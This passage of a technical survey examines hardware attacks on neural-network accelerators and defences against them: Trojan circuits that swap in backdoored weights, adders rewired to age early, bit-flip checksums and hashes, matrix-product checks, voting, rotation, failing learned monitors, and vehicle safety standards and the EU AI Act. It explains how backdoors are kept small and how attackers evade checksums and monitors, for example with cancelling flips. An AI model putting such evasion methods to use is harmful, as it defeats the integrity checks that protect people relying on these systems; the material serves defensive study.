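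### Making the backdoor small enough

The Trojan has little memory, so Warnecke and colleagues looked for backdoors that change very few weights. They retrained only the final layer, using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city, and added a penalty for changing weights. They compared three penalties with an older method without one. The table shows how many changes each method needed for the trigger to work 90% of the time before quantisation, and how many stored values differed afterwards.

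| Penalty | Changes before quantisation | Changes after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| None (older method) | 60 | 60 |
| Number of changed weights | 2 | 43,739 |
| Total size of the changes | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 12 | 12 |

Penalising only the number of changes produced two very large changes, which altered the quantisation of the whole layer. If weights run from −1 to 1, 8-bit steps are about 0.008 apart. Raising a single weight to 4 stretches the range and makes the steps about 0.02 apart, so nearly every stored integer changes. The Trojan would then have to store almost the entire layer.

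The researchers therefore penalised the total size of the changes. On the real FPGA board, changing seven weights no longer gave 90% success, so they changed more. With 30 changed weights, the backdoor worked on 78% of stop signs with the pattern, and with 40 or more it levelled off at about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at around 94%, the same as for the clean quantised model. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay.

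Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage matches the final layer alone, which has roughly 44,000 weights, so the 30 weights are a far smaller share of the whole network.

The attack requires access to the design or the factory and, later, to the device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for governments and large companies. They believe the Trojan would also work on ordinary chips, whose circuits are fixed at the factory, but they tested it only on an FPGA. *LATCH*, the 2026 attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch to trigger a planted backdoor, also needs access at two stages but requires no change to the chip.

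### Adders wired to wear out early

Heidary and Joardar propose a simpler kind of tampering in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (March 2026). Their attack only swaps wires inside the multipliers of the multiply-accumulate units, so that some transistors wear out sooner. It adds no trigger or payload circuit.

A multiplier contains many small adders, each of which adds three bits. The order of the bits does not affect the sum, but it affects which transistors are on and for how long. One common type of transistor becomes slower the longer it stays on. For each adder, the attacker simulates the six possible input orders and chooses the one that slows the circuit most over time. The chip works correctly at first but develops timing errors after some years.

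Nobody has built such a chip, but Heidary and Joardar simulated the circuits for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process and estimated the effect on several models. After four years, rewiring the slowest path through an 8-bit multiplier increased its delay by 29% compared with normal ageing. In a Wallace tree multiplier, a design meant for higher speed, the increase was 48%.

Manufacturers leave a timing margin for ageing, and the simulation included one large enough for four years of normal wear. With every adder rewired, 16% of all possible input pairs still took too long after four years. When the attacker rewired only the slowest path, the share was 3%. The models' accuracy stayed nearly constant in the early years and then dropped. With all the adders in an 8-bit multiplier rewired, accuracy fell by 55% for one image classifier and 15% for a language model. The largest loss in any test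 was 64%.

These figures depend on the ageing model and on how much the chip is used. A chip in a data centre may run day and night, but one in a car driven for an hour a day would take much longer to reach the same wear. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answers the chip gives or when they begin. The method suits sabotage of a competitor's product better than a targeted attack, especially since the failures would look like ordinary wear.

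### Looking for a Trojan

One way to find a Trojan is to compare a suspect chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emission with that of a chip known to be clean, called a golden chip. A Trojan's extra circuits draw extra power, but chips of the same design also vary. If they vary by around 5%, a Trojan that adds 0.24% to the circuit will be hard to detect. Warnecke and colleagues point out that if the designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan, there is no golden chip to compare against, because every chip contains the Trojan.

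Imaging can in principle reveal any circuit. A laboratory photographs the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and uses software to reconstruct the connections. This destroys the chip, so only samples can be checked. If the foundry made the change, a comparison with the original design should show it, even if it is only a swapped wire. If the change was already in a licensed block, the image will match the design, and somebody has to find the malicious part in an unfamiliar circuit. Warnecke and colleagues consider this out of reach in practice, even for governments when there are many chips to check.

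Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property. Unlike simulation, it can cover every possible input, but engineers must have a readable design and know what property to state. The rewired adders calculate the right sums, so they would pass a proof of correct addition. Finding them would take a separate analysis of how each transistor ages.

Engineers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) review these methods and try one on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. Their automated workflow identified what needed protection in one module, proposed attacks and wrote tests, which they ran in a simulator. The module, which receives configuration commands for the rest of the accelerator, accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission.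 It passed 30 on to working parts of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address.

Whether the missing access check is dangerous depends on the rest of the chip, which may block unauthorised senders before they reach the module. It is also not a Trojan. The workflow had the full source code and a known category of weakness to look for, but a Trojan designer would avoid familiar patterns, and licensed blocks often arrive encrypted. Hasan and colleagues warn that engineers need to confirm a language model's findings by simulation or formal proof.

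### Testing what the device actually runs

Developers can find some dormant backdoors by testing the final model file and compiler settings on the real chip. Ordinary accuracy tests are not enough, because the test images do not contain the trigger. A backdoor scanner would have to examine the converted model, which existing scanners do badly.

*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences against ordinary backdoors, which are active both at full precision and after quantisation. Only one, Neural Cleanse, detected them in the full-precision models, and none did after conversion to 8 bits. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits. Developers therefore need to scan both versions, because the original is easier to scan but a dormant backdoor shows only in the converted one. Compiled models are also harder to scan because the compiler usually removes the code needed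 to compute gradients, which some scanners rely on.

Comparing the chip's raw scores with those of the same quantised model run in trusted software is a stronger test than comparing labels. It might expose the Trojan in the Xilinx accelerator, which replaces the weights for every picture, with or without the pattern on the sign, so some scores should change slightly even when the label does not. Without tampering, integer arithmetic should give identical scores if the software copies the chip's rounding exactly. A factory test would find nothing if the attacker had not yet programmed the Trojan, so the owner would have to repeat the comparison while the device is in use.

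Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which the device sends weights to the accelerator. Their Trojan locates the weights it replaces by address and position, so it would no longer find them. This blocks the attack but does not reveal the Trojan.

### Signed models, secure boot and attestation

Digital signatures protect a finished file on its way to the device. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the model file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The device recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. With secure boot, each program that runs at start-up checks the signature of the next, beginning with code that nobody can change. Attestation lets the device use a key stored in its chip to prove to a remote server which software and model it has loaded.

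These checks take little time. If hashing takes 50 clock cycles per byte, a 32 MHz microcontroller needs about 1.6 seconds for a one-megabyte model, and many chips have a faster hashing circuit. The developer must keep the signing key secret. The device should also refuse older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed model with a known flaw.

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the developer signed it. If a developer downloads a model with a dormant backdoor, quantises it and signs the result, every device will accept it and attest to it correctly. A check at start-up also misses later changes, such as backdoors that an attacker adds by flipping bits in memory. In the Xilinx demonstration, attestation would report the correct hash while the accelerator calculated with different weights.

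Signing the original model and recording the exact version and settings of each tool would help a second party check the conversion by repeating it on a separate computer and comparing the hashes. If the tools always produce the same output from the same input, a mismatch would expose a quantiser that someone had altered on one machine. Comparing hashes would not expose the compiler attack, because every unmodified copy of the compiler activates the same backdoor.

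## Detecting and tolerating corrupted weights and computations

A check at start-up, such as attestation, cannot protect a model from faults that occur later. While the model runs, a device can check the model's stored weights or calculations, limit the size of any error, or spread each weight's influence so that no single bit matters much.

### Checksums and flips that cancel

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. The device keeps the checksums of the clean weights in on-chip memory, which is hard to attack, and recalculates them when it loads the weights.

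*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) adds up the weights in groups of up to several hundred. Its checksum is designed around the sign bit, because bit-flip searches nearly always choose it. In the paper's tests, all 1,000 flips against one small image classifier hit the sign bit, as did 913 of 1,000 against ResNet-18. A sign flip changes an 8-bit weight by 128, so RADAR stores only the two bits of each sum that are worth 128 and 256. A single sign flip always changes the 128 bit, and two flips in the same direction change the 256 bit.

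A plain sum of a group's weights can't detect two sign-bit flips in opposite directions, because the changes cancel. For example, flipping the sign bits of the weights 5 and −20 turns them into −123 and 108, which still add up to −15.

RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If it subtracts the second weight, the pair contributes 5 + 20 = 25 before the attack and −123 − 108 = −231 afterwards. The difference of 256 changes the checksum. But two flips in the same direction cancel when only one of the two weights is subtracted, so an attacker who has to guess the signs still gets a pair of flips past the check about half the time.

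Regrouping the weights helps more. RADAR builds each group from weights that lie far apart, at a secret spacing. A layer with 2.4 million weights has about 4,600 groups of 512, so if the grouping were random, two weights chosen by an attacker would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of sharing a group. If they don't share one, each sign flip is alone in its group and the check always catches it. RADAR's regular spacing is easier to guess than a random grouping, but it works on the same principle.

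With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 95% of the bit flips in ResNet-18. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to 60.7%, compared with 69.8% before the attack. The checksums take up 5.6 kilobytes, and classification took 1.8% longer on a simulated Arm processor. Groups of 128 raised accuracy to 66.3% but need four times the storage.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method but not its secrets, and who added ten flips meant to cancel the original ten. Detection fell sharply without regrouping but stayed at about the usual level with it. An attacker can also avoid the sign bit and flip the next most significant bit instead, but this took about 30 flips rather than ten, and a third checksum bit would detect them.

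An attacker who knows the secret key and grouping needs only two flips, one to do the damage and one to restore the sum. Liu and Chen (2026) demonstrated this on three language models in *Rotated Robustness*. Each device should have its own key and grouping, or an attacker could extract them from one unit and use them against the others.

### Hashes of the most sensitive layers

A hash mixes the weights so that changes do not simply cancel. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, calculate an 8-bit hash h of a whole layer by processing its weights x one byte at a time, in a secret order:

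h_new = T(h_old XOR x)

XOR compares two bytes and gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. Because T never gives the same output for two different inputs, changing one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the hash has about a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers where changing a weight's sign should affect the loss most. In tests that ran a progressive bit search 50 times against each of six image classifiers, hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. On a Jetson TX2 board, checking two layers of ResNet-18 took 0.7 milliseconds, while classifying an image took 198.5 milliseconds.

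Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers have hashes, but the search they tested was not designed to avoid those layers. An attacker who flips bits only in the other layers leaves every hash unchanged. Such an attack would probably need more flips, since the hashed layers are the most sensitive. Hashing all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would remove this weakness and needs only about 5.4 kilobytes of storage, but each check would have to read all 11 million weights.

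### Repairing weights without extra memory

After detecting a change, a device has to reload the model or continue with some weights set to zero. An error-correcting code can restore the exact bits, but it normally needs extra memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the check bits in the low bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly affect accuracy.

Their stronger code protects the top four bits of each weight in a block of 12 and corrects up to 12 errors per block. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors per block. The code therefore corrects any such attack on the protected layers, no matter how many bits it flips.

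A secret key also scatters each block's weights across the layer. The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using 500 chosen bit flips and a lighter code that corrects four errors per block. When neighbouring weights shared a block, some blocks had up to 14 errors and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the weights were scattered, the same flips caused at most three errors in any block, and accuracy was 94.9%.

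SANAI protects only part of the model, and an attacker can target the rest. In the ImageNet version of this test, the code corrected every error in the protected tenth of ResNet-18, but damage elsewhere left accuracy at 1.5%. A more capable attacker can also overload a block by flipping two bits in the same weight. On a small language model with a publicly known block layout, this attack needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did without protection.

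The paper's headline figure, a 0.41% increase in an accelerator's area, is for a checker circuit that uses a weaker code and only detects errors, so software has to correct them.

### Checking a matrix product

Checks on stored weights miss faults in the calculation itself, such as those from a voltage glitch. Most of a layer's work is one matrix product, and there is a cheap way to check it. If x_j is an input and W_jk is the weight from input j to output k, then each output is y_k = Σ_j x_j·W_jk. Adding up all the outputs and changing the order of the sums gives

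Σ_k y_k = Σ_k Σ_j x_j·W_jk = Σ_j x_j·(Σ_k W_jk) = Σ_j x_j·r_j

Here r_j is the sum of row j of the weight matrix, which the developer calculates in advance. The outputs must therefore add up to one extra weighted sum.

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the first input's weights are 1 and 4, and the second's are 5 and −2. The outputs are 17 and 2, which add up to 19. The first input's weights add up to 5 and the second's to 3, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 is also 19. If a fault turns the 17 into 21, the outputs add up to 23 instead of 19, and the device detects the error.

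For a layer with 256 outputs, the check adds about 0.4% to the number of multiplications. If the device keeps the row sums in protected memory, the check also detects most changed weights, unless the inputs they multiply are zero. Integer results must match exactly if the device compares them before rescaling and rounding. Floating-point results need a tolerance, and the check misses errors within it. It also misses faults in the activation function and in the layer's inputs.

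An attacker can also evade this check by raising one weight in a row by 128 and lowering another in the same row by 128, because both changes are multiplied by the same input and cancel for every picture. The device can guard against this by multiplying each output by its own secret number s_k before adding, and using r_j = Σ_k s_k·W_jk. If the secret numbers are random values from 0 to 255, any given set of output errors passes with a probability of at most 1 in 256, because once the other secret numbers are fixed, at most one value of a wrong output's secret number makes the errors cancel.

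An attacker who can inject faults could still try to make the processor skip the final comparison. A device exposed to such attacks would also need a glitch detector or a repeated comparison.

### A smaller network as a checker

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) checks a large network's final answer using a much smaller network that classifies the same picture. If the two disagree, the device runs the large network again and accepts its second answer.

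A larger checker can add less computation than a very small one, because every false disagreement requires a second run. In the paper's example, the main network is almost always right. A checker with 1% of its size and 80% accuracy adds 21% to the computation, 1% for itself and 20% for reruns. A checker with 5% of the size and 92% accuracy adds only 13%, and one with 10% of the size and 94% accuracy adds 16%.

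DeepDyve's checker can also treat similar classes as one, which avoids reruns but misses confusion between those classes. This lets the designer concentrate on dangerous errors, such as reading a stop sign as a yield sign. In tests on four image datasets, including one of traffic signs, DeepDyve reduced the risk by up to 90% with about 10% more computation.

Rerunning the network helps only if the fault is gone. Li and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare, so an attacker could not repeat it between two runs. But a flipped weight stays in memory, so the second run gives the same wrong answer and the device accepts it. A better procedure would check a hash of the weights after each disagreement and reload the model if the hash has changed.

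### Three copies and a vote

Three copies of a model can vote on the answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p = 0.01, and the errors are independent, then the vote fails with a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

This is about 34 times lower than the error rate of a single copy.

Errors in repeated runs are often not independent. If three runs read their weights from the same memory, one flipped weight can give all three the same wrong answer, so voting doesn't detect the error. Storing three sets of weights avoids this, but a dip in a shared power supply can still disturb all three calculations, and an adversarial picture causes the same error in identical models. If only one picture in 1,000 causes such a common error, the failure rate rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013.

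Majority voting among three copies can help a strong attacker. Someone who has a 90% chance of corrupting any one copy has a 97% chance of corrupting at least two of the three, although attacking all three takes more work.

Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) report in *Silent Blindness* that tripling a circuit and voting on the outputs takes about 2.3 times the circuit's area, presumably on top of the original. Duplicating the circuit and comparing the outputs takes about 1.15 times its area, but shows only that one copy is wrong, not which one.

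A designer can save memory by storing extra copies of only the bits whose corruption would do the most damage. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) proposes this for sign bits, because only a tiny share of them can wreck a model. Storing every sign bit three times adds 25% to the size of an 8-bit model, while protecting only 1% of the weights this way adds 0.25%, plus a list of those weights. The paper also reports that its attack, which needs no data, fully or largely defeated the existing defences it tested, so a designer should not assume that every attacker will choose the same bits as a standard search.

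### Limiting the size of an error

Clipping replaces any activation outside its normal range with the nearest limit. For example, if a bit flip turns a floating-point weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and the input is 0.5, the output becomes 16,384 instead of 0.25. If the normal maximum is 6, clipping reduces the output to 6, an error that later layers are much more likely to tolerate. Clipping requires one or two comparisons per activation, and many networks for phones already cap their activations at 6. The program must handle NaNs separately, because less-than and greater-than comparisons with a NaN are always false.

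Clipping protects quantised models much less, because bit flips in them rarely produce extreme values. The DeepDyve paper examined an older detector that raises an alarm when an activation is more than 10% outside the normal range. In an 8-bit classifier, none of the faults that changed the answer pushed the largest activation beyond its normal maximum, so the detector could not have caught them. An attacker who knows the limits can also try to keep the corrupted values within them.

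Binarised models limit the effect of a bit flip by restricting every weight in a layer to +w or −w, so a flip changes a weight by 2w. If a unit has 1,000 such weights and all its inputs are 1, its sum typically has a magnitude of about 32w, and one flip changes it by only about 6%. In an ordinary 8-bit layer, most weights are much smaller than the largest one, so flipping one sign bit can have as much effect as many normal weights together. A milder method trains the weights of an 8-bit model to stay close to two values, so that a flip has about as much effect as one normal weight.

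The restriction forces an attacker to flip many more bits, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar point out that it often lowers accuracy considerably. It also does not detect attacks. Another weak point is w, which each layer or channel stores as an ordinary number with many bits. Changing it rescales all the weights that use it. The device can protect these few numbers with hashes or extra copies.

### Rotated Robustness

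Liu and Chen first tested how OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, copes with random errors. They flipped each weight bit with a probability of 0.0003, which made about 200,000 flips per trial, and measured the model's perplexity. This model's perplexity is normally 25, which means that it predicts the next word about as well as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words. In most of the 500 trials the perplexity stayed near normal, but in 26 it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

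Some of these failures were traced to single bit flips, one of which raised the perplexity from 25 to 2,480. If each of the 26 failures came from a single flip, only about 180 of the model's roughly 680 million weight bits can cause such a failure on their own.

Corrupted weights are dangerous when they multiply unusually large activations. In one layer of OPT-125M, most input channels carry values between −0.2 and 0.2, but channel 706 reaches about 6. Changing a weight by ΔW adds an error of x·ΔW to the output, where x is the input activation, so the same bit flip causes an error about 30 times as large on that channel as on an ordinary one.

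Rotated Robustness spreads the large values over many channels. It multiplies the inputs X by a matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose Qᵀ. Q is a rotation, possibly combined with reflections, so Q·Qᵀ leaves everything unchanged and

X·W = (X·Q)·(Qᵀ·W)

For two channels with values a and b, the basic step produces (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Inputs of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give a weighted sum of 3.06. Applying the step to both the inputs and the weights changes the inputs to 4.38 and 4.10 and the weights to 0.57 and 0.14, but the weighted sum is still 3.06. If a fault then adds 1 to the first weight, the output is off by 4.38, compared with 6 without the step.

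Repeating the step d times spreads a channel's value over 2^d channels and divides its size by √(2^d). Nine steps spread a value of 6 over 512 channels, each carrying about 0.27. The method ranks the channels by their largest activation on sample text. It spreads the most extreme ones as widely as possible and uses fewer steps for the others to save time. The developer rotates and requantises the weights once, in advance, but the device has to rotate the inputs every time it runs the model.

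Liu and Chen then repeated the random-error test 1,000 times on each of four larger models. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of the trials and the other three in 0.1% or 0.2%. With rotation, no trial failed. This is a clear improvement for Qwen but weak evidence for the others, which had failed only once or twice without protection. Their worst results still improved a great deal, with the highest perplexity for Llama-2-7B falling from 934 to 6.4. RADAR failed in every trial because so many groups contained errors that zeroing those groups destroyed the model.

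The eight unprotected models in the study failed after a progressive bit search flipped 2 to 18 bits. With rotation, OPT-125M withstood 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 99, while the other six still worked after 100. The attacker could see the rotated weights and their gradients but did not know how the rotation worked.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to reproduce the error that one flip caused in the original model. This took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips, depending on the model. Ruining a model can take far fewer flips. The ordinary search ruined OPT-125M with about 80, while reproducing the error in that model took 1,906.

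A general-purpose rotation, designed to make quantisation more accurate, worked as well as the new method on most of the models. It was weaker against the search on the three smallest, where it withstood 40, 43 and 80 flips. On larger models, the new method's main advantage is speed. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, the new method added 5% to 14% to the time to read a prompt, while the general rotation added 14% to 68%. The new method also added up to 10% to the time for each new token (a word or part of a word) and at most 0.6% to storage.

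Rotation protects only the 8-bit weights of the large matrix products. It does not cover the 16-bit weights that rescale each layer's activations, because changing the order of rotation and rescaling changes the result. Guo and colleagues probably exploited these 16-bit weights when they ruined language models with a single bit flip, so an attacker who knows about the rotation could target them instead. Adding a hash to detect changes to them would be sensible.

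### What fits on a small device

The table gives rough overheads for a 32 MHz microcontroller with one megabyte of flash memory and a 20-layer model of 500,000 8-bit weights.

| Defence | Extra storage | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums for groups of 512 weights | 0.25 kilobytes | One addition per weight |
| Hash of every layer, with one shared table | 0.3 kilobytes | About 0.16 seconds per check, at ten clock cycles per weight |
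| Checker network with 5% of the weights | 25 kilobytes | 13%, by the example above |
| Two more copies of the weights, with voting | 1,000 kilobytes | Three times the computation |
| Clipping | A few bytes per layer | One or two comparisons per activation |
| 1-bit weights | None (saves about 440 kilobytes) | Retraining by the manufacturer |

Three full copies do not fit on this device. Checksums and clipping fit easily, and the row-sum check of matrix products also has acceptable overhead if the layers have many outputs.

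The choice of check also depends on how faults reach the weights. If a laser or electromagnetic pulse corrupts a weight as a microcontroller reads it from flash memory, the stored copy stays intact, so hashing that copy before or after the classification does not detect the fault. The row-sum check can detect it because it uses the results of the classification's own calculations.

Checking weights adds the least overhead when the device uses each weight many times. A convolutional layer may use a weight hundreds of times per picture, so one extra addition per weight adds little work. A language model uses each weight only once per new token for each text it is writing, and the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. In the H200 tests, RADAR's checksums added less than 5% to the time for reading a prompt, but made new tokens take 32% to 131% longer on the three larger models.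 Rotation is a better choice for such models, although the GPU has plenty of memory for checksums. Small image networks need rotation less, and nobody appears to have tested this version of it on them.

### When the monitor itself fails

A device can also use a second trained model to detect unusual behaviour. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to an accelerator to record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero. A small on-chip model uses these statistics to detect whether an attack has changed the weights. Unlike a hash check, it can raise false alarms. Its accuracy was up to 98% for image models and 74% to 95% for language models. This monitoring added less than 4% to the chip's area and about 10% to the running time.

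A monitor of this kind is a learned component too, and faults can disable it. *Silent Blindness*, by Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues (October 2026), reports the effects of simulated faults in 128 hardware malware detectors, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a processor's event counts. Each fault either permanently locked one decision to a single outcome or flipped one bit of a stored number.

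A fault is critical here if it makes a malware detector miss at least five percentage points more of the malware. On average, 5.7% of the faults in decision trees were critical, compared with 14.3% in detectors that use weighted sums, as neural networks do. In one decision tree, the worst fault reduced the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. In one weighted-sum detector, a single bit flip reduced that share to zero.

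Such a detector still classifies every program, usually as "harmless", so the user cannot distinguish its failure from a period without malware. The paper uses "silent" for milder faults, which change the detection and false-alarm rates by less than 0.1 percentage points. These made up 70.2% of the faults in decision trees. They do little harm on average, but they may hide a blind spot for one type of malware, and the defect remains unnoticed.

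In this study, giving equal votes to ten detectors trained on different samples of the data reduced the share of critical faults in 26 of 27 comparisons, but took about ten times the chip area. Protecting only the most important parts would take less area. For the decision tree above, the researchers calculated that protecting 16 of its 115 parts would cut the largest loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points and add about 35% to the detector's area. This calculation assumes that the protection works perfectly, and nobody has built the protected version yet.

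A regular self-test would reveal the worst faults with very little overhead. The device could store measurements from ten typical malware samples that the healthy detector recognises, and replay them in each test. If the damaged tree missed samples at the measured rate, it would recognise all ten less than once in 10,000 tests.

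## Standards, law and the case for trusting a learned component

Before selling a device, a manufacturer has to show that it is acceptably safe, and the defences described so far are part of the evidence. Engineers have two established methods for showing this. Functional safety covers parts that fail by chance or through design errors, and product security covers break-ins, but a learned component can fail without any of these.

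### One missed trailer, two causes

Suppose a camera watches the road for an emergency-braking system. A trailer is standing in the lane ahead, but the network does not detect it, so the car does not brake.

In the first case, a stray neutron has flipped a bit in one of the weights. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has a method for this. It ranks hazards by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. For the highest rank, its usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ an hour. Suppose the camera's memory has 10⁻⁵ bit flips an hour, error correction misses 1% of them, and one in 1,000 of those stops the network from detecting trailers. The rate of such failures is then 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, a hundredth of the target. A million cars, each driven for an hour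 a day, would together have one such failure about every 27 years on average.

In the second case, somebody has stuck a printed panel on the trailer whose pattern makes the network miss the trailer. The panel has no failure rate, because the risk is zero until somebody puts it up, and then every passing car with that camera may miss the trailer. The benefit of redundancy is also harder to calculate. If a camera and a radar each miss one trailer in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same trailer one time in a million. Multiplying the two rates is no longer valid if an attacker defeats both sensors.

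Product security does not obviously cover the panel either. It protects code, keys and messages, and the panel changes none of them. The camera's software still has a valid signature, and attestation would correctly show that the right model is running.

Feng and colleagues warn that assessing safety and security separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and motors. They also note that Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

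### What the vehicle standards cover

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity staff in contact, but leaves the analysis of attacks to other standards. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. It too leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineers.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, was published in August 2021. Engineers commonly use it to help meet United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Those rules became mandatory in the European Union for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, according to a timeline by the security company NCC Group (2025).

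Work under ISO/SAE 21434 starts with a threat analysis, which produces a list of cybersecurity goals. HORIBA MIRA (2026), a British vehicle-engineering company, explains how to give each goal an assurance level based on the threat's impact and the attack vector, or the route the attacker takes. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits this level, and each part of the car has to meet the highest level among its requirements. That level determines how thoroughly engineers develop and test the part.

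The panel is difficult to classify on this scale. Attack vectors usually range from physical contact with the device to a remote network connection, and remote attacks are considered more serious partly because they can reach many cars. The panel is a physical object, but it can affect every passing car without anyone touching the car. An engineer who classified it as a physical attack could give the camera too low a level.

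ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* also provides little detail on how to test the result. It includes guidance on penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, but finding a pattern that blinds a neural network takes different skills. HORIBA MIRA (2025) described the standard's requirements for verification and validation as very high-level. A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is intended to add detail, but it will contain only guidance.

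### Standards written for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It covers inadequate outputs, design errors and random hardware errors. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project.

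The introduction's list of five related publications does not include ISO/SAE 21434. The list covers only AI safety, so the omission does not prove that the rest of the document ignores attackers, but a company still has to connect the safety and security analyses itself. ISO scheduled the document for revision in February 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety for all industries. That report groups AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. In the easiest class, a standard such as ISO 26262 is enough. The report also discusses adversarial attacks and gives MagNet and Defense-GAN as examples of defences. Both are poor models to follow, because Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in 2017 and the 2018 study of masked gradients described earlier partly broke Defense-GAN.

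An engineer could use NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to check a threat analysis for missing attacks. However, the taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not set a minimum level of robustness for products.

### A safety case for a sign reader

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until test results or analysis can support each one.

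*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for a network that finds traffic signs. It derives the network's requirements from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A separate requirement limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would still allow a false detection about every three seconds, so the software that uses the network's output has to wait for several detections before it acts.

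The network also has to work in different conditions. Hawkins gives four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data should include every realistic combination of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 possible. The example starts with about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of sign, an average of roughly 30 pictures per combination, or fewer than one per combination for each type of sign. Synthetic rain, fog and glare fill some of the gaps.

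This list does not include attackers. A sticker covering 10% of a sign would count as obscuration, and the network could pass every test with ordinary obstructions but fail against a calculated pattern of the same size. Averages can also hide the problem. If one sign in 100 carries a sticker that hides it in every frame, and the network detects the others in 97% of frames, the overall detection rate is 96%. The network meets the 95% requirement even though every car that uses it misses that sign.

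A developer could add a claim about attackers to the same structure, for example that no printed pattern covering up to 10% of a stop sign can hide the sign in more than half of the frames within 80 metres. The evidence would come from adaptive attacks on the finished, quantised model, with patterns printed and photographed on real signs. It would still be weaker than the evidence about weather, because testing with attacks shows only how well the best attack found so far works. A tester can measure the effect of haze directly by adding it to pictures, and Hawkins reports that the chosen network met its accuracy requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

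The example assumes that engineers deal with random hardware failures elsewhere. A complete safety case would also need claims about the stored weights, the calculations and the tools that converted the model. It would then need to argue that these claims still hold when someone causes faults deliberately.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act also separates accidents from attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and suggests backups or fail-safe plans. A separate paragraph requires resilience against people who try to alter a system's behaviour, and calls for measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The paragraph that applies to the missed trailer would therefore depend on whether someone caused the miss deliberately.

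*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions and argues that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against anything that disrupts a system's performance.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them and changed which products they cover. The table lists the new dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them, and the rules for cars and machinery.

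| Product | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in biometrics or access to essential services | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products listed in Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B | Not directly |
| Cars, also in Section B | Not directly, but future vehicle rules have to take it into account |

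Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to the camera in the example. The European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those rules could eventually include a specific test for adversarial patterns, which the AI Act does not contain.

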